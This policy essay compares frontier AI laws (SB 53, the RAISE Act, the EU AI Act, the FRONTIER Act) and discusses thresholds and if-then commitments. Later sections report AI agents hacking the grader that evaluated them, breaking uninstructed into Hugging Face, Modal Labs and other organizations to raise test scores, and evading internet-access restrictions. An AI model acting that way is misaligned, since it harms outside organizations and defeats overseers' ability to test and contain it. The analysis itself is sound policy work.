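Many proposals would have officials revise the threshold on a schedule, which helps only if they know which way to move it. Heim and Koessler give reasons for both directions. Officials might lower it because methods have improved, or raise it because evidence suggests the covered models pose little risk or because more small organizations can afford to cross it. Changes in how well society can withstand an attack could justify moving it either way.

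The right number depends heavily on what the law is for. Suppose that 10^26 was exactly right in 2024.

| What officials want to keep constant | Threshold in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The dangerous ability it catches, if efficiency rises sixfold a year | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| The dangerous ability it catches, if efficiency triples each year | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| The price of the cheapest covered run | 2.2 × 10^26 |
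| The distance from the largest run | 2.5 × 10^27 |

Suppose one official wants a threshold that catches every model with a certain ability, and another wants one that catches only frontier models. After two years, their thresholds would differ by a factor of at least 225. More frequent reviews wouldn't narrow that gap.

A threshold tied to the frontier would at least keep the regulator's workload steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a rule that covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. Its median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year would be covered from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A regulator could recalculate the threshold every three months, so developers would know its value for that long.

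That rule gradually exempts models that were once considered dangerous enough to regulate. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, a new model with as much compute as today's largest will be exempt in about 17 months. If efficiency also triples each year, that new model will be equivalent to one trained today with nearly five times the compute of today's largest. Exempting it is acceptable if society has adapted by then, or if the main danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before. The rule is a poor way to deal with lasting dangers such as biological weapons.

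The rule also depends on knowing the size of the largest run, which companies increasingly don't disclose. A single very large run could exempt every other company. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would move to 5 × 10^26, and a competitor at 4 × 10^26 would have no duties. Defining the frontier by the ten largest models, or a similar group, would reduce that problem.

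A cost test like SB 1047's automatically raises the compute threshold as chips get cheaper. At the prices assumed above, $100 million would buy 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 2026 and 3.5 × 10^26 in 2028. But the number of covered models can still grow, because the cost of frontier training has been rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. A developer that kept up with that trend would go from a $30 million model one year to one costing more than $100 million the next.

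A cost test also doesn't account for better methods. If a developer could reproduce a dangerous ability from 2024 for $7 million in 2026, the run would fall far below a $100 million threshold, even if officials tracked chip prices carefully.

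## How do later laws decide whom to regulate?

Most frontier AI laws still start with a compute threshold, even though these thresholds go out of date. American legislators have tried to compensate by applying the heaviest duties only to developers that are rich as well as heavy users of compute. The European Union uses a lower threshold, applies it to the model alone, and lets officials overrule it.

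| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Who can change the threshold | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | January 1, 2026 |
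| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developers above 10^26 operations; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, registration with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Legislature | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Very large frontier developers | Similar disclosure, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Civil penalties | Legislature | January 1, 2027 |
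| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All such models; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation for all; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for systemic risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, in either direction | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill of July 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations, with two higher tiers set by revenue and spending | From release reports up to continuing outside assessment | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Commerce Department, upward only; otherwise Congress | Mostly one year after enactment |

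### Why legislators added revenue

When the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed a revenue test for SB 53 in July 2025, its only stated reason was to avoid burdening startups. A better reason is that as chips get cheaper, a compute test alone would eventually cover companies with few lawyers and engineers to spare. A revenue test would still exempt them from the heavy duties.

SB 1047 had handled the same problem with its $100 million cost test, which would have required someone to work out the market price of the computing for each model. Revenue is already in a company's accounts, and it gives some indication of whether the company can afford to comply.

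Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. It roughly tracks how many people use a company's products, which matters for harms that spread through ordinary use. But a thief can steal a model's weights before the model has earned anything, and a model can escape its developer's control during testing.

The July version of SB 53 would also have let California's attorney general redefine "large developer" every year from 2027. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general would have had to consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could check the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but is hard for outsiders to check, as the uncertainty over GPT-4.5 shows. Revenue is easy to check when a company publishes audited accounts, but many AI developers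 are private and don't publish them.

But if the attorney general found that poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general could only send the legislature a proposal. The final statute gives officials even less power. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them.

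### Does SB 53 exempt companies below $500 million?

Amodei's January essay says that SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is nearly right about SB 53's fines, but wrong about its duties, some of which apply to companies below that threshold.

The statute calls any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations a "frontier developer", regardless of its revenue. A frontier developer must publish the basic report on each release and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models, or punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial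 danger.

The section on civil penalties, however, covers only "large frontier developers", the ones above $500 million. A smaller developer that concealed a critical safety incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not seek a fine under that section, though an employee who suffered retaliation could still sue. So Amodei's description fairly describes the financial risk a small company faces, but not its legal obligations.

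This probably affects very few companies today, because most companies that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations earn more than $500 million. It will affect more as chips get cheaper. By 2028, the lighter duties could be the only ones that apply to a sizeable group of developers, and the state would have little way to enforce them.

### New York and Illinois followed California

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that used training cost to decide whom to cover, as SB 1047 did. Amendments replaced this test with California's combination of compute and revenue. They kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is tighter than California's 15 days, and created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services where large developers must register.

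Illinois went further by requiring audits. An auditor can check whether a company follows its published framework, which readers of the framework can't do. But the company still writes the framework, so it could pass an audit with a weak one.

A bill in Utah, HB 286, used the same figures as California, with its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it failed after the White House called it "unfixable". Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in 2027. The bill also set a user threshold for one duty, requiring large developers to have a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. A user threshold makes sense for that duty because the harm depends on how many children use the product and hardly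 at all on training compute.

When states copy each other's definitions, a developer needs to work out only once whether it is covered. That removes part of the "patchwork" that supporters of federal preemption complain about, although the deadlines and paperwork still differ. Copying also means that a model outside California's definition will probably fall outside New York's too.

### The EU's presumption

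The EU AI Act has no revenue test for general-purpose models. Every company that puts one on the European market must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said it would generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

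Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

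Unlike the American thresholds, a presumption allows a developer to present evidence that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission finds the evidence too weak, the duties still apply. California legislators had removed a similar option from SB 1047.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, data, benchmark results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. No American statute in the table includes an equivalent power to designate models, so the EU's system is the best suited to a small model that turns out to be dangerous.

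The European Commission can also amend the threshold as technology changes, without waiting for a new law. This flexibility means that a developer below the threshold can't be sure it will stay outside the heavier rules, and that the Commission needs enough expertise to judge which small models deserve attention. The EU covers more companies because its threshold is lower and it has no revenue test.

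### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees because it also covered research funding, teacher training and workforce programs. The sponsors therefore split most of it into 11 smaller bills and introduced the rules for powerful models separately, as the FRONTIER Act. By mid-September, the House Science Committee had approved the 11 bills, while the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

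The July text creates three classes of developer. Each higher class has all the duties of the ones below it.

| Class | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework, annual compliance audit, registration, reports on internal use |
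| Very large frontier developer | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

Revenue and spending are counted over the preceding 36 months and include affiliates, so a company can't avoid a class by moving its research into a subsidiary. The middle class's revenue threshold averages only about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's. Its spending threshold averages about $333 million a year, so spending will usually decide which developers qualify.

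Requiring companies to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds matters more than the amounts. A company that spends $40 billion on AI over three years but earns $4 billion belongs to the middle regulatory class, and one that spends the same but earns $40 million belongs to the lowest. The framework that Anthropic published in June covers companies with either high revenue or high research spending, so a developer with rich investors can't avoid the duties by having few customers.

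The bill counts money spent on security and evaluation toward its spending thresholds, so a company just under a threshold could cross it by testing its models more thoroughly. This is unlikely to change companies' behavior much, since testing is a small part of most AI budgets, but legislators could easily exclude those costs.

Developers in the lowest class must include in their release reports any assessment of catastrophic risk made under their safety framework, but only the two higher classes are required to have a framework. A small developer without one could therefore publish a complete report with no assessment of catastrophic risk. Unlike SB 53, though, the bill lets the government fine these developers up to $1 million a day for each violation.

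Developers in the middle class must have a framework that sets out how they decide that a model is dangerous, who outside the company tests it, and how they protect its weights. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements within 180 days after enactment. Those requirements could go beyond SB 53's disclosure approach, depending on how strict they are. Large developers would also have to name their main owners when they register, and pay fees that fund the register.

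Under the bill, officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. They would also have to take account of advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency", even though better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold.

### What the outside verifiers would judge

An auditor would check each year whether a large developer followed its own framework. For the very largest developers, an "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the framework was good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

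Suppose the relevant catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A model with $30 billion in expected benefits would pass if the chance of catastrophe, after all precautions, was below 3%. With $60 billion in expected benefits, it would pass below 6%. The bill allows more risk for a more valuable model, unlike the aviation and nuclear limits described earlier, which set a maximum regardless of the benefits. It also doesn't specify who has to receive the benefits, although profits would go to the developer's owners and the risk would fall on everybody.

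The verifier would report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it would respond, and the verifier would have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the findings, including the verifier's judgment of the response. The bill doesn't require developers to accept the verifier's recommendations, but it requires the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

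A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. That gives it a reason to point out problems. But the developer chooses its own verifier, and victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for willful misconduct causing death or serious physical injury. A careless verifier would face little risk from lawsuits, so the department's willingness to revoke licenses would matter a great deal.

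The assessments become compulsory only a year after the department licenses the first verifier able to do them. If no organization had both the expertise and the required independence from the AI industry, the most demanding part of the bill would never take effect. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether a market for such organizations is developing.

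### What states would lose

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says this clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own agencies.

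The June draft would have preempted some other laws. Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The July clause covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk, so AB 2013 would probably survive. But the July clause has no end date, while the June preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

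Preemption might also reach developers that the bill doesn't regulate. The bill defines a developer as anyone who builds an AI model, with no minimum amount of compute. It defines catastrophic risk as coming only from frontier models, so a state might still be able to require disclosure about dangerous smaller ones. But the clause on incidents covers safety or security incidents involving any AI model. Read literally, it would stop a state from making a small biology laboratory report the theft of its model, even though the federal bill would impose no requirements on that laboratory. A court might read the clause more narrowly.

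Critics also objected that the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, lacks the protections the June draft would have given whistleblowers across the AI industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation raised this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online critique, points out that the bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially but would do nothing for an employee fired for doing so. SB 53's protections for employees might survive preemption because they aren't on the list of three areas.

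### Trahan's November rewrite

On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won control of Congress, Trahan released a summary of a new version. It replaces the ban on state rules with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full text by November 29.

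Lau and colleagues, citing a Politico report, add that the new version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. These audits would cover a danger that a compute threshold handles badly, because AI systems could make training more efficient and so reduce the compute needed for a dangerous model.

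The July bill answers an objection to the June draft from Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group. In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, she said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". But with a federal floor, it can be hard to tell whether a state law is more protective. California's SB 53 is weaker than the July bill on incident reporting, since it gives developers 15 days instead of three, but stronger on whistleblowers, whom the July bill doesn't protect. If a court compared the laws as a whole, all of SB 53 would either survive or be preempted. If it compared them provision by provision, developers would have to follow the stricter version of each duty.

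Neither approach would give the industry the single national standard it wants. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told a panel on December 1 that the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach or not". At the same event, Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC said Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If Congress did that, few state laws would be stricter and the argument over floors would matter less.

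Fiefia, also on the panel, criticized a three-year preemption, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit was in the June draft. His objection applies more strongly to the July text, which would displace state laws indefinitely, and much less to Trahan's rewrite.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but he had not agreed to Trahan's changes by December 1. Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier safety legislation in the new Congress, but notes that divided government makes its scope and timing hard to predict. A Democratic House may be more willing than President Trump to accept a bill that lets strict state laws stand.

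### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a more thorough change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would choose which companies to regulate by features of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, and suggest $1 billion as a possible threshold. The duties would then apply to the company's conduct as a whole instead of to one model at a time.

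The main argument for regulating companies rather than models is that much of the danger doesn't come from any single finished model. A laboratory may have poor security, use unreleased systems to run its own research, or combine several models in one product. A law that regulates companies can cover how they manage each of these activities without having to fit it to the definition of a model.

An entity-based rule would also automatically cover a model like GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's framework has to apply only to its models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If GPT-5 fell below that line, the company would still be registered and audited, but the framework would not have to cover its best model.

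The American laws have moved little toward regulating companies. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both use company size to reduce the number of developers with heavy duties, but neither uses it to cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

The most obvious objection to an entity-based rule is that it misses small companies. If efficiency improves quickly enough, a firm spending $20 million could build what only the largest laboratories can build today. Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold would become too high over time, though probably more slowly, because a company's total spending includes the failed experiments behind its successful model.

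A spending threshold can also cover the wrong companies. A carmaker might spend more than $1 billion a year on self-driving software that could never help anyone make a weapon. Legislators could exclude it by covering only companies that also build general-purpose models, but they would then have to define those models, which would bring back some of the old difficulty. Companies could also dispute what counts as AI research, or split the work among partners that each stay below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's rule on affiliates would stop a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting itself up, but it might not stop two unrelated companies from avoiding it by sharing a project.

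A company above the spending threshold might also have to assess every minor model it builds, including those far less capable than anything already available. Regulators can avoid this by letting the company exempt its low-risk models. An early version of SB 53 allowed this if the company explained how it chose them.

The objections are good reasons to keep some test of the model. They are weaker as a defense of the current American laws, which consider a developer's size only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. A law could instead cover any company that either trained such a model or spent more than a set amount on general-purpose AI. That would cover more developers than SB 53 does, but still only a few dozen at most if the spending threshold were high.

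### Three invented companies

Three examples show where these tests agree and where they don't:

- A large laboratory trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. It earns $12 billion a year and spends $15 billion a year on AI development.
- A startup trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It spends $1.5 billion a year of its investors' money, has earned $12 million in three years, and has a few European customers.
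- A small firm trains a 30-billion-parameter language model on two trillion tokens, then on 20 billion tokens of answers bought from a frontier model. It earns $4 million a year and sells in Europe.

The small firm's run takes about 3.6 × 10^23 operations by the formula given earlier. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. If the frontier model uses 400 billion parameters for each token, generating its answers took another 1.6 × 10^22 operations, for a total of just under 4 × 10^23. At $140 million for 10^26 operations, the total compute costs less than $600,000.

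| Rule | Large laboratory | Startup | Small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Full duties | Basic reports and whistleblower protection, without civil fines | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act | Full duties | Not the full duties | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Full duties, with audits | Not the full duties | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | Basic documentation |
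| FRONTIER Act | Highest class | Lowest class | Nothing |
| Spending over $1 billion a year | Covered | Covered | Nothing |

All of the rules cover the large laboratory, so the choice of test hardly matters for it, but they differ on the startup. Legislators added revenue tests to protect companies that can't afford compliance, but this one plainly can. Even at ten times the highest estimate of reporting costs quoted earlier, about $8 million a year, compliance would take roughly half a percent of its spending. Its model is also twice as large as the threshold. The revenue tests exempt it from a safety framework and an audit only because it doesn't have many customers yet.

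The FRONTIER Act would reach the startup sooner than California's law would. Once the startup's revenue over three years passed $50 million, it would join the bill's middle class of companies and, after the bill's first year, have 90 days to publish a framework and arrange an audit. California's revenue threshold is $500 million in a single year. Removing the revenue condition from the middle class would close the gap completely, without adding any company that spends less than $1 billion in three years.

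The small firm falls far below the threshold in every American test. New York's original bill had a special rule for distilled models, but it applied only if the computing cost more than $5 million. The EU would require some documentation, and once someone noticed the model, it could designate it if it proved dangerous.

Under the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders, if the Secretary of Commerce suspended a frontier model, the order would also apply to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted in concert with them. It would probably not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had bought answers through the public service.

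Regulating the laboratory that sold the answers would be more practical, because it can see when one customer is collecting billions of tokens. The FRONTIER Act requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it protects unpublished weights from theft. The Act could also require the developer to explain how it protects against copying through the model's answers, which would put the duty on a company the law already covers.

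## When would narrow rules no longer be enough?

In January, Amodei argued for starting with light rules, with a promise of heavier ones if strong evidence of concrete danger appeared. That promise means little unless people agree beforehand on what evidence would count and who would judge it.

Evidence can come at several stages. A laboratory test may show that a model could help a beginner make a pathogen. Later, an AI system may do something dangerous in the real world without hurting anyone. The last stage is actual harm. The evidence becomes more convincing at each stage, but there is less time to act on it.

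It also matters who judges whether narrow rules are still enough. Developers run most of the tests, and a bad result costs them money. Legislators don't have that conflict of interest, but they depend on developers for much of what they know about frontier AI.

### Agreeing on a trigger beforehand

An if-then commitment is a promise or legal duty to take a specified step if a specified event occurs, such as a test result or an incident. As a hypothetical example, a developer might commit that if a model triples a beginner's chance of completing a difficult step in making a pathogen, it will not release the model until hired attackers have tried for 200 hours to get past the safeguards and failed.

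The main attraction is that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the commitment. If the safeguards cost $100 million, a skeptic who sees a 5% chance that any model will reach the trigger expects to pay $5 million, while someone who sees an 80% chance expects to pay $80 million and thinks the money well spent. A legislature that put such a commitment into law would also save time, because it would have finished debating the duty before the evidence arrived.

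Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both work this way, and both are voluntary. OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, including "High" and "Critical", and attaches safeguards to them.

### How a trigger fails

A test can miss a dangerous ability. If a test detects the ability 80% of the time and developers build ten models that have it, the chance of catching all ten is about 11%, assuming the errors are independent. The chance is lower still if models recognize tests or interfere with the scoring. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack into the "grader" that was evaluating them.

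A company can also change the conditions that trigger its own safety commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026, a month after Amodei's essay. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But it means the commitment is weakest when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. The episode makes voluntary commitments hard to rely on, and it is a good argument for a law that binds every competitor at once.

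Finally, somebody has to enforce the commitment. Under a voluntary policy, the company itself writes the trigger, runs the test, interprets the result and decides whether it has done enough. SB 53 improves on this a little, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy. The document with legal force may therefore not be the one that guides the company. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game.

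### The break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs, a cloud company, without being told to attack either one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as an autonomous effort to get a higher score on the test. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

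Transparency laws did not bring the OpenAI case to light. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. SB 53 was in force, but most of its definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether the July incident qualifies, but even if it does, the developer's report goes to a state office and not to the public.

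A disclosure rule probably wouldn't have prevented the break-ins either. A rule requiring developers to seal off tests of dangerous abilities might have prevented them, but SB 53 leaves such precautions to the developer.

People also disagree about what the incident shows. Amodei concedes that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that a more capable swarm with equally misguided aims could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Others see ordinary negligence by a company that failed to isolate a test. Either view gives a reason for a containment rule, which would be narrow and fairly cheap, but they differ on whether developers should slow down. Developers can fix the isolation and carry on if that was the whole problem. But if the problem was the agents' behavior, better isolation would help only for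 a while, because a more capable agent will be better at escaping it.

### The pauses and the critical model

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced his company to pause its own training, according to Axios. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. In September it stopped more work after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz's *AI #195* mentions among that week's new models. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

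No law required any of these pauses, and the public learned of them because the companies chose to disclose them. The pauses are evidence that competition doesn't make stopping impossible, but much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year, or while a rival was about to overtake it. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, but the company alone decided when it had met that condition.

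On September 1, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first time it had given a model that rating. Two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. This is the clearest case in 2026 of an if-then commitment having an effect, since OpenAI's tests found the ability and the company then disclosed it and restricted access.

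SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, so it may have made the rating harder to hide. But OpenAI's framework is older than the law, and SB 53 could not have stopped the release if OpenAI had decided no restrictions were necessary.

Judged by the January standard, the evidence on cyberattacks was strong by the autumn. A developer had rated its own model as critical, and AI agents had broken into real companies without instructions to do so. The evidence on loss of control was a serious warning, though very little damage had occurred. Amodei wrote in June only that the risks from biological weapons might soon follow. A legislature that matched each duty to the evidence would therefore have had good grounds for binding rules on hacking and on containing tests, and weaker grounds for the rest.

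### Does Amodei's September position follow from January?

In September Amodei asked for much more than that. He wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, citing the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He thought self-improvement had drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

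His plan has three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise get in the way.
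3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

There is a good case that Amodei's position in September follows from what he wrote in January. He had said that governments should strengthen the rules if the evidence warranted it, and by September there was more evidence. In January he had already called legislation "the only solution" to the commercial race, in a passage Lockwood quotes in his notes on the essay. In June he wrote that more aggressive measures might become necessary if the most powerful systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

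He says he didn't ask for a slowdown in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the extra time, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair answer on technical research but less convincing on legislation, since Congress could have used two extra years in 2023 whatever the models were like.

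The September position still departs from January's. A surgical rule targets a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, while slowing the improvement of AI in general also delays models that would have cured diseases or written better software. Amodei is unusually emphatic about how valuable those models would be. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that he went beyond his earlier proposals by asking the industry to manage its overall pace.

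He also changed the kind of evidence he relied on. In January he wanted strong evidence of imminent, concrete danger before heavier rules. His September argument depends heavily on a forecast of what a more capable swarm could do within a year. The forecast may well be right, but if a well-informed person's forecast is enough, some critics had already offered one in January. The best reading is that he still thought rules should grow with the evidence, but lowered his standard of evidence because he thought there was less time left.

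### The speed limit

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. The first three would make developers assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The other two would limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors and slow frontier development overall. According to Hot Air, the first two principles would require developers to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would let the government block training and internal use as well as release. That would cover the Hugging Face case, which a check before release could not have prevented.

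Anthropic also set itself a small speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and the wait could grow. If a company takes 90 days to build each model with the help of the last one, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by about 13%. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

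Several critics think the wrong person is proposing this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself when Amodei's company is winning. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position. Amodei comes close to saying so when he claims that coordination would let companies do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, goes further, claiming that the outside evaluators would come from a network of people with financial or personal ties to Anthropic.

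The government could meet the objection about evaluators simply by choosing and paying them itself. A more immediate problem is that evaluators may not see enough. OpenAI made the same commitment as Anthropic, but Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, because both have trade secrets to protect.

### Why companies asked for rules

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9, three days before Amodei's essay. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI researcher, who had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

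The prisoner's dilemma, which Axios refers to, explains why companies would ask for rules that bind them. Suppose two companies each choose whether to be careful or to race. The numbers in this invented example are what one company gains.

| | The other is careful | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 8 | 2 |
| Race | 10 | 4 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 4 each, although they would get 8 each if both were careful. A penalty of 3 for racing changes this. Racing would then bring a company 7 if the other is careful and 1 if the other races, compared with 8 and 2 for being careful. Both companies would therefore be careful, and neither would incur the penalty.

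This also shows the weakness of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, so it adds no penalty to the table. It could still help if auditors make it easier to see who is racing, since some companies may race only because they suspect the others of doing so. Amodei welcomed it for supporting steps similar to embedded evaluators.

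The companies had asked for a national rule, but for the time being they had only an accord promising that they would regulate themselves. It stopped well short of a slowdown, which Trump had already rejected. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

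### Review before release

In May 2026, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model, the Trump administration was weighing a requirement for government clearance before the release of some frontier models, according to the National Law Review. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The executive order that Trump signed in June created a voluntary scheme instead. Axios reported at the time that Amodei wanted the order to make testing compulsory.

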